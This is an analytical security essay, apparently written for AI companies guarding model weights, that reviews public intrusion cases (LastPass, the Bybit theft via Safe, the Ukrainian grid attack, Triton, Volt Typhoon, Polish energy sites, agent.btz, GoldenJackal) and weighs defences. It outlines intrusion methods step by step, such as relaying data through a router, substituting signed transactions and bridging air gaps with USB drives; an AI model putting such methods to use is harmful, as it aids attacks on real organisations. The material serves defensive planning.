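Microsoft had started a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. In the programme's first progress report, in 2024, the company said it now creates, stores and automatically replaces its token-signing keys in hardware security modules, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. If the modules work as intended, a key never enters the memory of an ordinary machine, so it can no longer end up in a crash dump. Automatic replacement also limits how long a stolen key stays useful.

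Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) directly links the next round of changes, which Microsoft reported in April 2025, to Storm-0558. By then, Microsoft had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory so that the rest of the host computer can't read it. One standard library checked 90 per cent of the tokens that Entra ID, Microsoft's corporate identity system, issued for the company's own applications. Using a single library addresses the mistake that let a consumer key open government mail, but different code still checked the other 10 per cent. By November 2025, about 95 per cent of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens were confidential virtual machines.

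These measures protect the key better than they protect the signing service. DigiNotar's intruder got his certificates by taking over the signing software, without ever extracting a key. Encrypted memory makes such a takeover harder for someone who controls the underlying computer, but it doesn't help against someone with a valid administrator's account on the signing machine itself.

SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack* reports that Microsoft has removed unused tenants of the kind that Midnight Blizzard entered. Microsoft also reported in April 2025 that 92 per cent of "employee productivity accounts" used phishing-resistant login methods. That figure is weak evidence about old test accounts, and a better login method wouldn't have removed the test application's access to corporate mail.

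All of these figures are Microsoft's own. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) warns that attackers now use leading AI models to find flaws and link them into attack paths faster than people could by hand. Tracing permissions from a forgotten account to a valuable system is this kind of work. Microsoft says the same models speed up its defences, so it can look for such paths itself, but an intruder needs only one important path that Microsoft has not removed.

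## Engineers and administrators whose machines reach both sides

Even a well-separated enclave needs people to install software and repair faults, which they usually do from a computer. If that computer also handles email or runs programs from the Internet, an intruder who takes it over can use its access to the enclave. Attackers did this at a defence company in 2020, at the password manager LastPass in 2022 and at the cryptocurrency firm Safe in 2025. North Korea is suspected of sponsoring the attack on the defence company, and the American government blames it for the theft that followed the attack on Safe. Nobody has publicly identified LastPass's attacker as a state.

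### The defence company's administrators

*Lazarus targets defense industry with ThreatNeedle* (February 2021), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes an intrusion at an unnamed organisation. Kaspersky attributes the malware, ThreatNeedle, to the hacking group Lazarus. It doesn't accuse a government, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of the defense industry* (2021) lists North Korea as the suspected sponsor.

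The company had a corporate network segment, whose computers could reach the Internet, and a restricted segment, which held sensitive data and had no Internet access. Company policy forbade any transfer of information between the two. But the same administrators looked after both segments and could connect to either through a router, a machine that passes traffic between networks. The router meant that the restricted segment had no air gap, although Kaspersky calls it "completely isolated".

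In late May 2020, the intruders sent phishing emails about COVID-19 in the name of the organisation's medical centre. The first attempt failed because the organisation's copies of Microsoft Office blocked macros, which are small programs inside documents. The intruders wrote again to explain how to switch macros on, and a third time to correct their instructions, which had been for the wrong version of Office. On 3 June an employee opened an attachment, which gave the intruders control of a machine in the corporate segment. They collected passwords and moved from machine to machine until they controlled the administrators' workstations, from which they could enter the restricted segment.

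Getting data out was harder. The network didn't route traffic directly between the segments, so the intruders' usual malware couldn't send files from the restricted segment to their servers. On 2 July, 29 days after the first infection, they got the password for the router's most powerful account and logged in to the router's settings page. Kaspersky doesn't know how they got the password, but suggests a browser on an infected computer may have saved it. They set up a web server on the router to relay traffic between the two segments. From 10 July they also stored malware on the router and infected machines in the restricted segment with it. Those machines sent stolen files out through the router.

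These intruders used the router the way DigiNotar's intruders had used its public web server in 2011. Machines on both sides were allowed to contact it. It's hard to administer an enclave remotely without such a machine. Keystrokes have to go in and the screen's contents have to come out, so a company can't put a data diode on that connection.

Kaspersky doesn't say how much data the intruders stole. They controlled the router for at least 79 days, from when they began storing malware on it until 27 September, when they set it to delete its logs automatically. At a steady 10 megabits per second (an invented rate, and a modest one for an office network), they could have moved about 8.5 terabytes in that time. A relay like this might carry a model's weights if nobody were watching it. A constant stream of data out of a segment that is supposed to send nothing should be easy to notice, but only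 if the company monitors the router from a machine that the intruders don't control.

### LastPass and the home computer

LastPass stores its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In August 2022 an attacker took over an employee's company laptop and used it to enter the development environment, where its programmers work. According to Sophos' *LastPass source code breach*, the attacker impersonated a developer after the developer had logged in with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. LastPass noticed and expelled the attacker within four days.

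By then the attacker had copied encrypted credentials for the company's backup database. ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* reports that LastPass thought the decryption keys were safe because it kept them outside the area the attacker had entered. My TechDecisions explains that the keys were available in two places, a segregated platform that coordinated the backups and a restricted set of folders in LastPass's corporate vault. Only four engineers could open those folders, and the attacker targeted one of them at home.

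The attacker got into the engineer's home computer through a known flaw in Plex, a media-streaming program. A keylogger, which records keystrokes, then captured the engineer's master password. The attacker also stole a cookie that marked the computer as trusted, which let them skip multi-factor authentication, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Fines LastPass £1.2m After 2022 Breach*. Hackread's *UK’s ICO Fine LastPass £1.2 Million Over 2022 Security Breach* adds that the engineer had linked personal and business accounts under a single master password. The corporate vault contained an access key for LastPass's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud storage and a key for decrypting the backups.

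NetSec.news' *LastPass Says DevOps Engineer's Home Computer was Hacked* dates this second attack from 12 August to 26 October. The attacker used valid credentials, so the activity looked legitimate until AWS raised alerts. In *LastPass breach update*, the security researcher Palant (2023) worked out that the breach affected people with active accounts between 20 August and 16 September. The copying must therefore have continued until at least mid-September, about five weeks after the second attack began.

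The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined LastPass £1,228,283 over the breach. The ICO's *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025) says about 1.6 million British customers were affected and identifies the attacker only as "a threat actor". Researchers have since linked several cryptocurrency thefts to the breach, according to TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass*. The thefts suggest a criminal more than a spy, although North Korea steals cryptocurrency too. As with DigiNotar, the breach shows that the route works even though it is uncertain who the attacker was.

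In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, LastPass said the attacker targeted the engineer because of the security controls around its data centres. LastPass had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible. If it's right, the company's separation worked where it existed, and the attacker got around it through someone who was allowed in.

The case is also good evidence for the weak claim that a foothold makes a later attack easier. Palant writes that the attackers learned about the four engineers during the August intrusion. The attackers were in the development environment for four days at most, but they kept what they had learned or copied after they were expelled. An intruder who reads an AI company's email this year could likewise find out who will administer the new cluster, lose access to the office network, and still target those people at home two years later.

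The passwords in customers' vaults stayed encrypted even after the theft, because LastPass never held the customers' master passwords. An AI company can't protect weights in quite the same way during training. Its chips have to decrypt the weights to work on them, so the company must keep the means to decrypt them somewhere.

### Safe's developer and Bybit's signers

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept a large share of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet. A cold wallet's signing keys are meant to stay off the Internet. At least three authorised people had to sign before any money could leave. They signed through a website run by another company, Safe. Safe's website displayed each transaction and collected the signatures.

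On 4 February 2025 a developer at Safe, probably tricked by someone, downloaded what appeared to be a stock-investment simulator, which infected the developer's laptop. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe describing the developer as "one of the very few personnel that had higher access". The attackers stole session tokens for Safe's AWS account. Like the login tokens in the Microsoft cases, these temporary credentials let the attackers in without the password or the second proof of identity.

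The attackers were in Safe's cloud account by 5 February, according to the security company Elastic's *Bit ByBit*. They tried and failed to register their own device for multi-factor authentication, which would have let them log in without the laptop. Heise's *Billion-dollar coup* reports that Safe made its staff authenticate again every 12 hours. The attackers therefore had to rely on sessions the developer opened, and they kept to the developer's working hours.

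They explored for almost two weeks before they altered the code of Safe's website. Heise dates the change to 17 February. The earliest public trace of the malicious code is in a copy of the site archived on 19 February. The theft happened on 21 February, 17 days after the laptop was infected.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked through the altered code. It left other customers' transactions alone. When one of Bybit's signers was about to approve a transfer, it took these steps:

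1. It saved a copy of the real transaction.
2. It put a different transaction in its place and sent that to the signer's wallet for signature.
3. After the signer approved, it restored the original details and kept the signature for the substitute.

The substitute transaction overwrote the record of which program Bybit's wallet should run, replacing it with the attackers' program, but moved no money itself. The attackers then used their program to empty the wallet. Two minutes after the malicious transaction, they put clean files back on Safe's website, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea five days later.

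The security firm Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems. Under the clean source principle, Bybit was still exposed, because the developer's laptop controlled Safe's cloud account, the account controlled the website, and the website controlled what Bybit's staff signed. The attackers also didn't need to steal Bybit's keys. *The Safe{Wallet}/Bybit incident report and mitigation strategies*, by the security consultancy Distrust, argues that keeping a key offline isn't enough, because an attacker may only need to get the wrong thing signed with it. DigiNotar's hardware security module had failed in the same way.

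For an AI company, the closest parallel is a supplier whose software the training cluster installs. An attacker could take over the laptop of one of the supplier's engineers and alter the software without entering the AI company's office network. The Bybit theft is therefore strong evidence that a state can get past a well-guarded boundary through one person's computer, but weaker evidence about what an intruder can reach from a foothold in the victim's own network. Like DigiNotar's certificates, stolen cryptocurrency takes very little traffic to move, so the case also provides little evidence about whether an intruder could copy model weights out.

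Attackers had used this method before. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by another security firm, Trail of Bits, connects the theft with two in 2024, of $230 million from the exchange WazirX and $50 million from Radiant Capital. In each case, the attackers took over the computers people used to manage the systems and didn't need a flaw in the wallet software.

### Which defences would have worked

Four defences come up repeatedly in discussions of such attacks. A dedicated administration machine is a computer that staff use only to run the protected system, with no email, web browsing or personal software. A hardware security key is a small device that a user must plug in or touch to log in. Short sessions make stolen tokens expire sooner. Two-person approval prevents anyone from making an important change alone. The table gives a judgement, based on published accounts, of whether each defence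 would have stopped the attack as it happened.

| Defence | Defence company | LastPass | Safe and Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated administration machines | Probably, if the corporate segment couldn't reach them | Probably | Probably |
| Hardware security keys | Possibly, at the router's login page | Probably not | No |
| Short sessions | Probably not | Possibly, if the cloud key had also expired quickly | No, but they would have slowed it |
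| Approval by two people | Possibly, for changes to the router | Probably, for use of the decryption keys | Probably, if someone had checked the live website |

Dedicated machines work best because all three attacks depended on a computer with two uses. Safe's developer ran the fake simulator on the same laptop that held the cloud sessions. A laptop used only for writing and testing code would have held no sessions for the malware to steal. LastPass's engineer could open the corporate vault on a computer that also streamed films. In *ICO issue fine of £1.2m for UK GDPR failings*, the law firm Trethowans notes the regulator's warning that letting staff use personal devices for work can bring "real risks".

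A second computer for each administrator would not have been enough to protect the defence company. The intruders were moving through the corporate segment with stolen passwords, and they could have reached any dedicated machine that was in that segment and accepted those passwords. The router's settings page would also have had to refuse connections from every machine except the dedicated ones.

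For the most valuable systems, Distrust recommends going further and giving administrators laptops that have never been online and have had their wireless hardware removed. This suits rare tasks such as signing a software release, but not watching a training run and fixing it at short notice, which needs a live connection to the cluster. An engineer who can't search the web for an error message on a dedicated machine will also want to copy it to another computer, then copy the solution back. If the company allows this by USB stick or shared folder, it creates a new path into the enclave.

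Hardware security keys protect well against an attacker who steals a password and uses it elsewhere. They might have helped at the defence company, where a password was enough to open the router's settings page. They're much weaker against malware on the engineer's own machine, because the malware can wait until the engineer has logged in, as happened at Safe. According to LastPass's update on its breach, as reported in TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineers home computer*, the attacker similarly captured the master password after the engineer had passed multi-factor authentication. If the vault had required the hardware key every time it was opened, the stolen cookie would have been useless, but the attacker could still have copied the vault's contents while the engineer had it open.

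Short sessions have the same weakness. Safe's 12-hour limit didn't stop attackers who stayed in its cloud account for over two weeks. A one-hour limit would have forced them to steal tokens more often and given Safe more chances to notice, but they could still have stolen new ones from the infected laptop. Expiry might have helped more at LastPass, where the vault contained a stored AWS access key. Keys of that type normally work until someone revokes them. If the key had lasted an hour, the attacker would have had to keep returning to the engineer's computer.

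Requiring two people to approve a change helps only if the second person sees something the attacker hasn't altered. CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that, before the theft, Safe required several colleagues to review any change before it went live and kept source code separate from the management of its servers. According to Heise, when people asked how malicious code could have passed these reviews, Safe's chief product officer replied only that the attackers had manoeuvred cleverly. Sygnia found that the attackers had changed files directly in the cloud storage behind the website, after the review stage, so probably nobody reviewed the code.

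Bybit's signers failed for a different reason. There were at least three, but they all relied on the same website. Their hardware wallets, the devices that hold the signing keys, could have shown them the substitute transaction, but only as long strings of characters that few people could interpret. The substitute also resembled a legitimate transaction that Bybit had made in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and didn't carefully check what they were signing.

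A second check works better when it doesn't depend on the first. Distrust proposes that after one engineer installs new code, another should independently confirm that the running version matches the reviewed source. At Safe, someone would have had to repeat this comparison regularly, because the attackers changed the files outside the normal release process. LastPass could have split its decryption key so that using it required any two of the four engineers, and compromising one home computer would not have been enough.

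### How the risk grows with the number of people

An attacker who can get in through any engineer's computer has more chances when there are more engineers. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access to an enclave has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of having a compromised device. The chance that all N people avoid compromise in a year is 0.99^N, so the chance of at least one compromised device is 1 − 0.99^N.

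For 20 people, perhaps the operations team of a small enclave, this comes to about 18 per cent a year. For 150 people, perhaps a research group that runs its own experiments there, it is about 78 per cent. Over two years the figures rise to 33 and 95 per cent. With 150 people, the company should therefore expect a compromised device eventually and design the enclave to withstand one. It can also make each device safer. If dedicated machines cut the yearly risk per person to 0.1 per cent, the yearly chance for 150 people falls to about 14 per cent.

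The formula assumes that compromises happen at random, but an attacker chooses targets. It would have put the chance of at least one of LastPass's four engineers being compromised at less than 4 per cent a year, yet the attacker compromised one within weeks. A small team is easier to protect, but it also leaves an intruder who learns the names with fewer people to investigate.

A compromised device leads to a crossing only if the enclave accepts that device or the device holds a credential that works from somewhere else. The engineer's account must also have useful permissions, and the intruder has to act before anyone notices. The first laptop that LastPass's attacker took over gave access only to the development environment. Storm-0558 held a Microsoft engineer's account for months in 2021, and there is still no direct evidence that the account led to the signing key. If one compromised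 device in ten led to a crossing (another invented figure), the yearly chance of a crossing would be about 2 per cent for 20 people and 14 per cent for 150.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Most companies run a device-management system, a central service that installs software and changes settings on every employee's computer. An intruder who controls it can put malware on all of them in an afternoon. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year of this happening, on top of the individual risks. For 20 people, the chance of at least one compromised device barely changes, from 18 to 20 per cent. (If the original 1 per cent already included this risk, the true figure would be below 18 per cent, because some compromises would happen together.)

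The shared management system has a much larger effect on two-person approval. If compromises are independent, the chance that two particular approvers both have compromised devices in the same year is 1 in 10,000. With the shared management system, it is about 1 in 50, or 200 times higher. Adding a third approver hardly helps, because an intruder who controls the management system would control that person's computer too.

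A new cluster's first staff will probably come from the old office. If the company gives them new laptops on the day the cluster opens and forbids them to use anything else, an intruder who had infected their old laptops would have to start again. But if the IT department enrols the new laptops in the office's existing device-management system, an intruder who controls that system can infect them before anyone logs in to the cluster.

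## Power and industrial companies, from office networks to control systems

Power companies and factories have spent decades trying to stop intruders in their office networks from reaching the machinery. States have repeatedly tried to get from one to the other, and some have waited in the office network for a long time first. These cases are therefore better evidence than the earlier ones of how long intruders can keep their access.

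A typical industrial company has an office network for email and accounts, and a control network for the computers that run physical equipment. In the control network, small computers called controllers open valves, stop turbines or trip breakers. Above them are the servers and screens from which operators watch the site and send commands. The usual plan for these layers, called the Purdue model, puts the office network at the top and lets each layer exchange traffic only with its neighbours. Firewalls control the traffic, and an intermediate zone often prevents office machines from connecting directly to control machines. The control network is the company's enclave. It often has no air gap, because managers want production figures, engineers want to fix distant substations without driving there, and suppliers want to service the equipment they sold.

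### Ukraine's power grid in 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reconstructs the attack without addressing who was responsible. SANS trains security specialists, and E-ISAC shares warnings among North American electricity companies.

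The intrusion began with emails to office staff, apparently as part of a wider campaign in the spring of 2015 that reached many Ukrainian organisations. The emails carried Word and Excel files that installed malware called BlackEnergy 3 if the reader enabled macros. The intruders recorded keystrokes, collected passwords and targeted the directory services that control who can log in. Analysts at SANS and E-ISAC think they soon abandoned the malware and logged in with real users' accounts instead. They had been in the network for more than six months when the power went out.

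The intruders crossed into the control networks through the virtual private networks (VPNs) that staff used to connect from the office. A VPN is an encrypted connection that lets a computer elsewhere behave as if it were on the network. These VPNs apparently asked for no second proof of identity, so a stolen password was enough. The firewall allowed remote administration, and nobody seems to have been watching the control networks for unusual activity.

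After the crossing, the intruders still had to learn the software that ran the grids, and they worked out how to operate a different program at each of the three companies. They also wrote faulty firmware for the converters that pass commands from the control network to the substations, and probably tested it on their own equipment. In at least one company, they found the backup power supply on the network and reconfigured it so that the company's own buildings would lose power too.

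The three attacks started within half an hour of each other. The intruders took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out and opened the breakers. The public count of affected substations is 27, but SANS and E-ISAC consider this too low, as one company alone had reported 30. The intruders then loaded the faulty firmware so that operators couldn't close the breakers remotely, wiped computers, and tied up a call centre with thousands of calls. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours.

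The intruders opened the breakers with the operators' own software, not with malware. The software accepted commands from anyone at an operator's workstation. The outline of the attack is well established, but the details of how the intruders got from the office network to the control systems are less certain. The American government team that went to Ukraine interviewed staff but couldn't independently review the technical evidence. SANS analysts did see some of it.

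SANS and E-ISAC couldn't tell whether the intruders already planned to attack the grid when they sent the emails, or thought of it after getting inside power companies. The second possibility resembles the worry about AI companies, which is that a state can collect footholds widely, with no particular plan, and later pick out the ones that lead somewhere valuable.

### Triton and the safety controllers

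On the evening of 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of Petro Rabigh, a refinery complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*. Such systems halt the process when it becomes dangerous, using controllers separate from the ones that run the plant. Intruders had accidentally set off the shutdown while trying to install malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers.

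E&E News reports that the intruders got into the company's office computers through a poorly configured firewall. *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, by Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) at the security company FireEye, describes what followed. FireEye investigated the intrusion and attributed it to a research institute in Moscow owned by the Russian government. The intruders spent almost a year in the company's networks before they reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. On the way, they got into the system that ran the plant but left it alone. They put most of their effort into moving towards the control network and staying hidden, and didn't browse files or copy out large amounts of data. From the workstation, they worked on the controllers outside normal hours, when fewer people would be there to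 respond to an alarm.

"Almost a year" is better supported than the much longer wait given in some accounts. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* dates the hackers' entry into the plant's systems to 2014, years before they found a way to the safety controllers. That date probably comes from the intruders' tools. Miller and colleagues found programs that the group had built in 2014, and tasks with a start date in April of that year, but they state that the date is unrelated to the timeline of this intrusion.

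### Volt Typhoon's five years

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the American government ties to the Chinese state. It is the closest parallel to the intruders in the AI company's office, because American agencies believe it is gaining access now for use in a later crisis. They present their evidence in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory by CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from allied countries. The agencies saw signs that the group had kept its access to some victims' office networks for at least five years.

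This evidence supports the premise that intruders can remain in a network until an enclave opens much better than RAND's figure, which rested on a study of software flaws. Two years looks short by comparison. However, the five years apply only to some victims, and several victims were small organisations with limited security. The group also did very little once inside, which made it harder to notice. An intruder who read an AI company's mail every day to follow its plans for a cluster would give defenders more to find.

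The group usually got in through flaws in Internet-facing routers, firewalls and VPN equipment. It then obtained an administrator's password and used tools already on the victims' machines, so its activity looked like routine administration. It copied the database containing every account's scrambled password from the servers that ran the office directory, and probably cracked the passwords on its own computers. It also came back for newer copies. In one organisation it likely took the database from three servers over four years, and in another it copied the database twice in nine months. Changing passwords therefore doesn't shut out an intruder who can still copy the new ones.

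CISA reports one confirmed case in which the group moved into a control system and was in a position to enter a second. At a water utility, the group spent nine months moving through the office network to a server next to the control equipment. There it looked through a remote-login program's saved connections, which may have given it access to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

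The agencies report no actual disruption by Volt Typhoon, only what it could have disrupted. They are highly confident that the group is waiting for a crisis, because it chooses targets with little value to ordinary spies and does almost nothing with its access. But an intruder who can't get any further may leave much the same traces, and most of the compromises the agencies saw were in office networks. The advisory is strong evidence that state hackers can stay in an office network for years, but much weaker evidence that they can usually move from there into control systems.

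A 2025 case study by Dragos describes one of the smaller victims, the electricity and water utility of Littleton, Massachusetts. The case study advertises the security monitoring that Dragos sells to industrial companies. Dragos calls the intruders Voltzite, a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon. RTO Insider's *Dragos Outlines Voltzite Electric Utility Breach* calls this the group's first known attack on an American electric utility. Dragos found the intruders moving between machines by remote desktop and file sharing "close to the utility's OT", meaning its control equipment. Littleton removed them and rearranged its network. Before that, office and control traffic had shared a network, so the intruders had little or no boundary to cross. The case is evidence of the group's aims, but it doesn't show how well the group would do against a separate enclave.

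### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and frost, intruders attacked energy sites across Poland. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national teams for responding to computer attacks, published its *Energy Sector Incident Report* a month later. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, added a second heating plant, which had taken more than three months to investigate.

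| Target | Where the intruders started | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Exposed firewalls at the sites themselves | Grid operators lost contact with the sites, but generation continued |
| Heat and power plant with nearly 500,000 customers | The company's internal network, through its VPN | Security software stopped a file-wiping program, and heating continued |
| Manufacturing company | The company's internal network, through an exposed firewall | Intruders released a file-wiping script |
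| Heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents | A wind farm, then a private mobile network | A turbine stopped briefly, but customers kept their supply |

The intruders at the wind and solar farms didn't need to go through an office network. Each site had a firewall with a VPN login page on the Internet that required no second proof of identity. Much of the equipment behind it still had its factory passwords, which the intruders used to load corrupted firmware, delete files and lock the owners out.

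Of the four, the large heating plant is the most similar to an AI company's situation. Between March and July 2025, somebody entered through the plant's firewall, reached a jump host and then the servers that ran the company's directory. In July they copied the whole directory. Intruders were active there again late in the year, and CERT Polska thinks they were probably the same people but couldn't confirm it. The VPN's web page offered saved shortcuts to the jump host, some with the password already filled in, so anyone who could log in to the VPN could also get into the jump host.

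On 29 December, the intruders used the directory's system for distributing settings to send a file-wiping program to the company's computers. Security software noticed changes to decoy files and halted the program on more than 100 machines. The intruders also overwrote parts of the disks on servers. Earlier in the year, they had opened files on machines whose names included "scada", a common abbreviation for control systems. CERT Polska doesn't report that they operated the plant's equipment.

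The route into the smaller heating plant took 11 days and, as far as investigators could reconstruct it, bypassed the plant's office completely:

1. At one of the wind farms, the intruders got from the firewall into a cellular router. The router connected the farm to a private mobile network that the grid operator used for its sites.
2. On 18 December they began to scan that network. Its settings let any device on it contact any other.
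3. They found a controller at the heating plant that still had its factory password. It was also connected to the plant's control network.
4. They spent a week exploring the plant's network, including on a Sunday and on Christmas Day.
5. On 29 December they stopped the controllers for the steam turbine and the water treatment system, then locked them with a password.

While exploring, the intruders tried to log in to the plant's own firewall and failed, then failed again three days later. The failures didn't stop them, because they were already behind the firewall. The plant's staff at first blamed the shutdown on contractors working on the site that day.

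CERT Polska attributed the campaign to a group called Static Tundra. *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) links that group to Russia's FSB security service. According to the Wikipedia article *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*, the security companies ESET and Dragos instead named Sandworm, a different Russian group.

On one day, what was probably a single state operation did more physical harm through an 11-day route than through an internal network it may have held for nine months. This is evidence against the claim that a foothold in the office almost inevitably leads to the enclave, but it shouldn't reassure anyone building one. Under the clean source principle, the smaller plant's list of dependencies should have included the grid operator's mobile network and every device on it, at sites the plant didn't own. CERT Polska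 recommends trusting such a network no more than the Internet when the plant doesn't control its settings.

### What the intruders gained by waiting

These intruders spent months in an office network and gained passwords, documents and knowledge of how people worked. Not all of this would be useful against a cluster that didn't yet exist.

Passwords mattered most in Ukraine, where the intruders used them to log in to the VPN and reach the control systems. They are also the advantage that a new cluster can most easily remove. If the cluster has its own accounts and nobody reuses an old password, the passwords in the stolen directory won't work there. An intruder would then have to wait until the new administrators typed or saved their new passwords on a machine that he controlled. Volt Typhoon's behaviour suggests that some intruders would do so. In one organisation the group looked for a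 network administrator's browsing history, then returned about four months later for the files holding the passwords saved in the browser and the key to decrypt them. In other cases it targeted the personal email accounts of network and IT staff, who might be easier to reach at home, as LastPass's engineer was.

Diagrams of the old network lose their value when the company builds a new one, but the plans for the new one are office documents, which intruders in the office network may be able to reach. Volt Typhoon took drawings and manuals for control systems, relays and switchgear, and looked through folders that held construction drawings. The intruders in Poland also got into some victims' cloud accounts, where they were particularly interested in emails and files about modernising control networks. They may have wanted to know which weaknesses would soon disappear. The files would also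 have shown them the design of the next network before it was finished. No public account shows that intruders used such plans to enter a network built later, so how much the plans help is unknown.

Routines are harder for a company to change, because the same people tend to move to the new site. Volt Typhoon extracted records of successful logins, apparently to learn when particular people worked, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen accounts outside those hours. The intruders in Ukraine needed months of observation because they had to learn to run a power grid. A thief who wants model weights has less to learn about the machinery, but needs to know where the files are and what an ordinary large transfer looks like, both of which staff discuss by email.

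### How far the comparison with AI clusters holds

Industrial sites are in some ways harder to isolate than a training cluster. Substations are scattered across a region and usually have no staff, so operators must control them remotely. A cluster occupies one building or a few, and the company can staff each one. But operators send a substation a small set of predictable commands, so a firewall can be configured to allow only those. Researchers using a cluster change their code constantly and want to see the results at once, so a connection that narrow would frustrate them, and they would press for exceptions.

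Control equipment also stays in use for decades, and much of it dates from before anyone expected attacks. A new cluster needn't inherit that problem, but age explains only part of the Polish attack. Some of the controllers could check the digital signature on new firmware, but the sites had never switched the check on. Some other devices still had a vulnerable default account enabled because the installers hadn't followed the manufacturer's advice. New equipment with the same settings would have failed in the same way.

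The biggest difference is how much data intruders have to move. A command to stop a controller is even smaller than one of DigiNotar's certificates, and the intruders in Ukraine needed control of the operators' screens only briefly. None of the industrial cases shows that intruders could hide a transfer of terabytes.

Control networks and training clusters also differ in which direction of data flow matters most. A control network mainly has to keep commands out, so some industrial sites use a data diode, which lets readings leave and nothing enter. Around a training cluster, the same device would let an intruder who had planted malware inside send the weights out. A diode pointing inwards would stop the theft but let tampered software in. The industrial cases are closer to tampering with a model than to stealing one, because tampering needs no large outward transfer.

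Saboteurs also have more reason to wait than thieves do. Turning off a country's power is most useful in a war, so a group like Volt Typhoon can hold its access for years without using it. A thief who can copy a valuable model gains nothing by waiting, unless he expects a better one soon and fears that the first theft would give him away. Five years without disruption is therefore weak evidence that Volt Typhoon can't reach control systems, but a similar period without theft from an AI company's enclave would be better evidence that intruders couldn't reach it.

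A training cluster also has industrial equipment for cooling and power. CISA says Volt Typhoon's access could have let it manipulate heating and ventilation in server rooms, among other things. If a contractor monitors the cooling through a cellular modem, and the cooling controllers share a network with the machines that manage the chips, the cluster has the same kind of entry point as the Polish heating plant. An intruder could use it without ever entering the company's office network.

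## Networks with no cable to the outside

Most of the enclaves in the earlier cases had a working connection to the outside, and intruders found it. An air gap removes every such connection, so an intruder can't log in to the enclave from an office machine. But people still carry files across on USB drives, and spies have used those drives to reach air-gapped networks since the mid-2000s.

### A worm on American classified networks

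In 2008 a worm called agent.btz got onto American military networks. That December the Pentagon admitted that the worm had infected some computers but didn't say whether it could have affected critical systems, according to Route Fifty's *Malware targets U.S. military computers* (2008). Two years later William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, disclosed in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that it had. He wrote that the infection began when someone plugged a flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code got onto a US Central Command network and spread undetected to classified and unclassified systems.

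The worm copied itself to every drive attached to an infected computer, along with a small file that made Windows run the copy when someone plugged the drive into another computer. *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, a Defense Department report of a later talk, says the worm reached the classified network after someone used a thumb drive to move data there from the unclassified one. Lynn admitted that the department had until then believed nobody could break into its classified networks. RAND repeats a story that the drive had been lying in a parking lot on the base. The two accounts could describe different moments in the infection, but Lynn's is more worrying because it involves only a routine task.

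Nobody has publicly confirmed that any data left. Lynn wrote only that data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control". Threatpost went further, reporting that data "was then transferred". A worm on an air-gapped computer can't contact its operators' server, so stolen files would have had to leave on a drive or through an accidental connection.

According to Brookings, the Pentagon took nearly 14 months to remove the worm. It temporarily banned removable drives and switched off the Windows feature that ran programs from them automatically. In 2011 Dawn reported that new versions were still appearing on American networks.

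Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but Brookings reports that insiders doubted this. If they were right, the agent.btz worm reached classified networks without anyone aiming it at them. That would make it fairly good evidence that malware can cross air gaps, though poor evidence of what a state can do.

### GoldenJackal's use of USB drives

In October 2024, the security company ESET published a much more detailed account of a later campaign by GoldenJackal, a spying group that ESET hasn't tied to any government, although a phrase in one of its tools suggests its developers may speak Russian. ESET found the group's tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in August and September 2019, and again in July 2021. From May 2022 to March 2024, the group repeatedly attacked a national government organisation in a European Union country.

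The tools from August 2019 used ordinary USB drives to pass files between a computer with Internet access and an air-gapped one. ESET reconstructs the exchange like this:

1. The intruders already control the connected computer. When someone plugs in a drive, a worm copies itself and a program called GoldenDealer onto it. The worm probably hides a folder on the drive and takes the folder's name and icon.
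2. Someone carries the drive to the air-gapped computer and clicks on the false folder. GoldenDealer installs itself and saves a description of the computer to the drive, including its users and installed programs.
3. The drive goes back to the connected computer. The copy of GoldenDealer there sends the description to the intruders' server, which returns programs for the air-gapped computer.
4. On the drive's next visit, the air-gapped computer's copy of GoldenDealer runs those programs. Nobody has to click on anything this time.
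5. Another program copies documents from the air-gapped computer to the drive. When the drive returns to the connected side, a tool called GoldenRobo uploads them.

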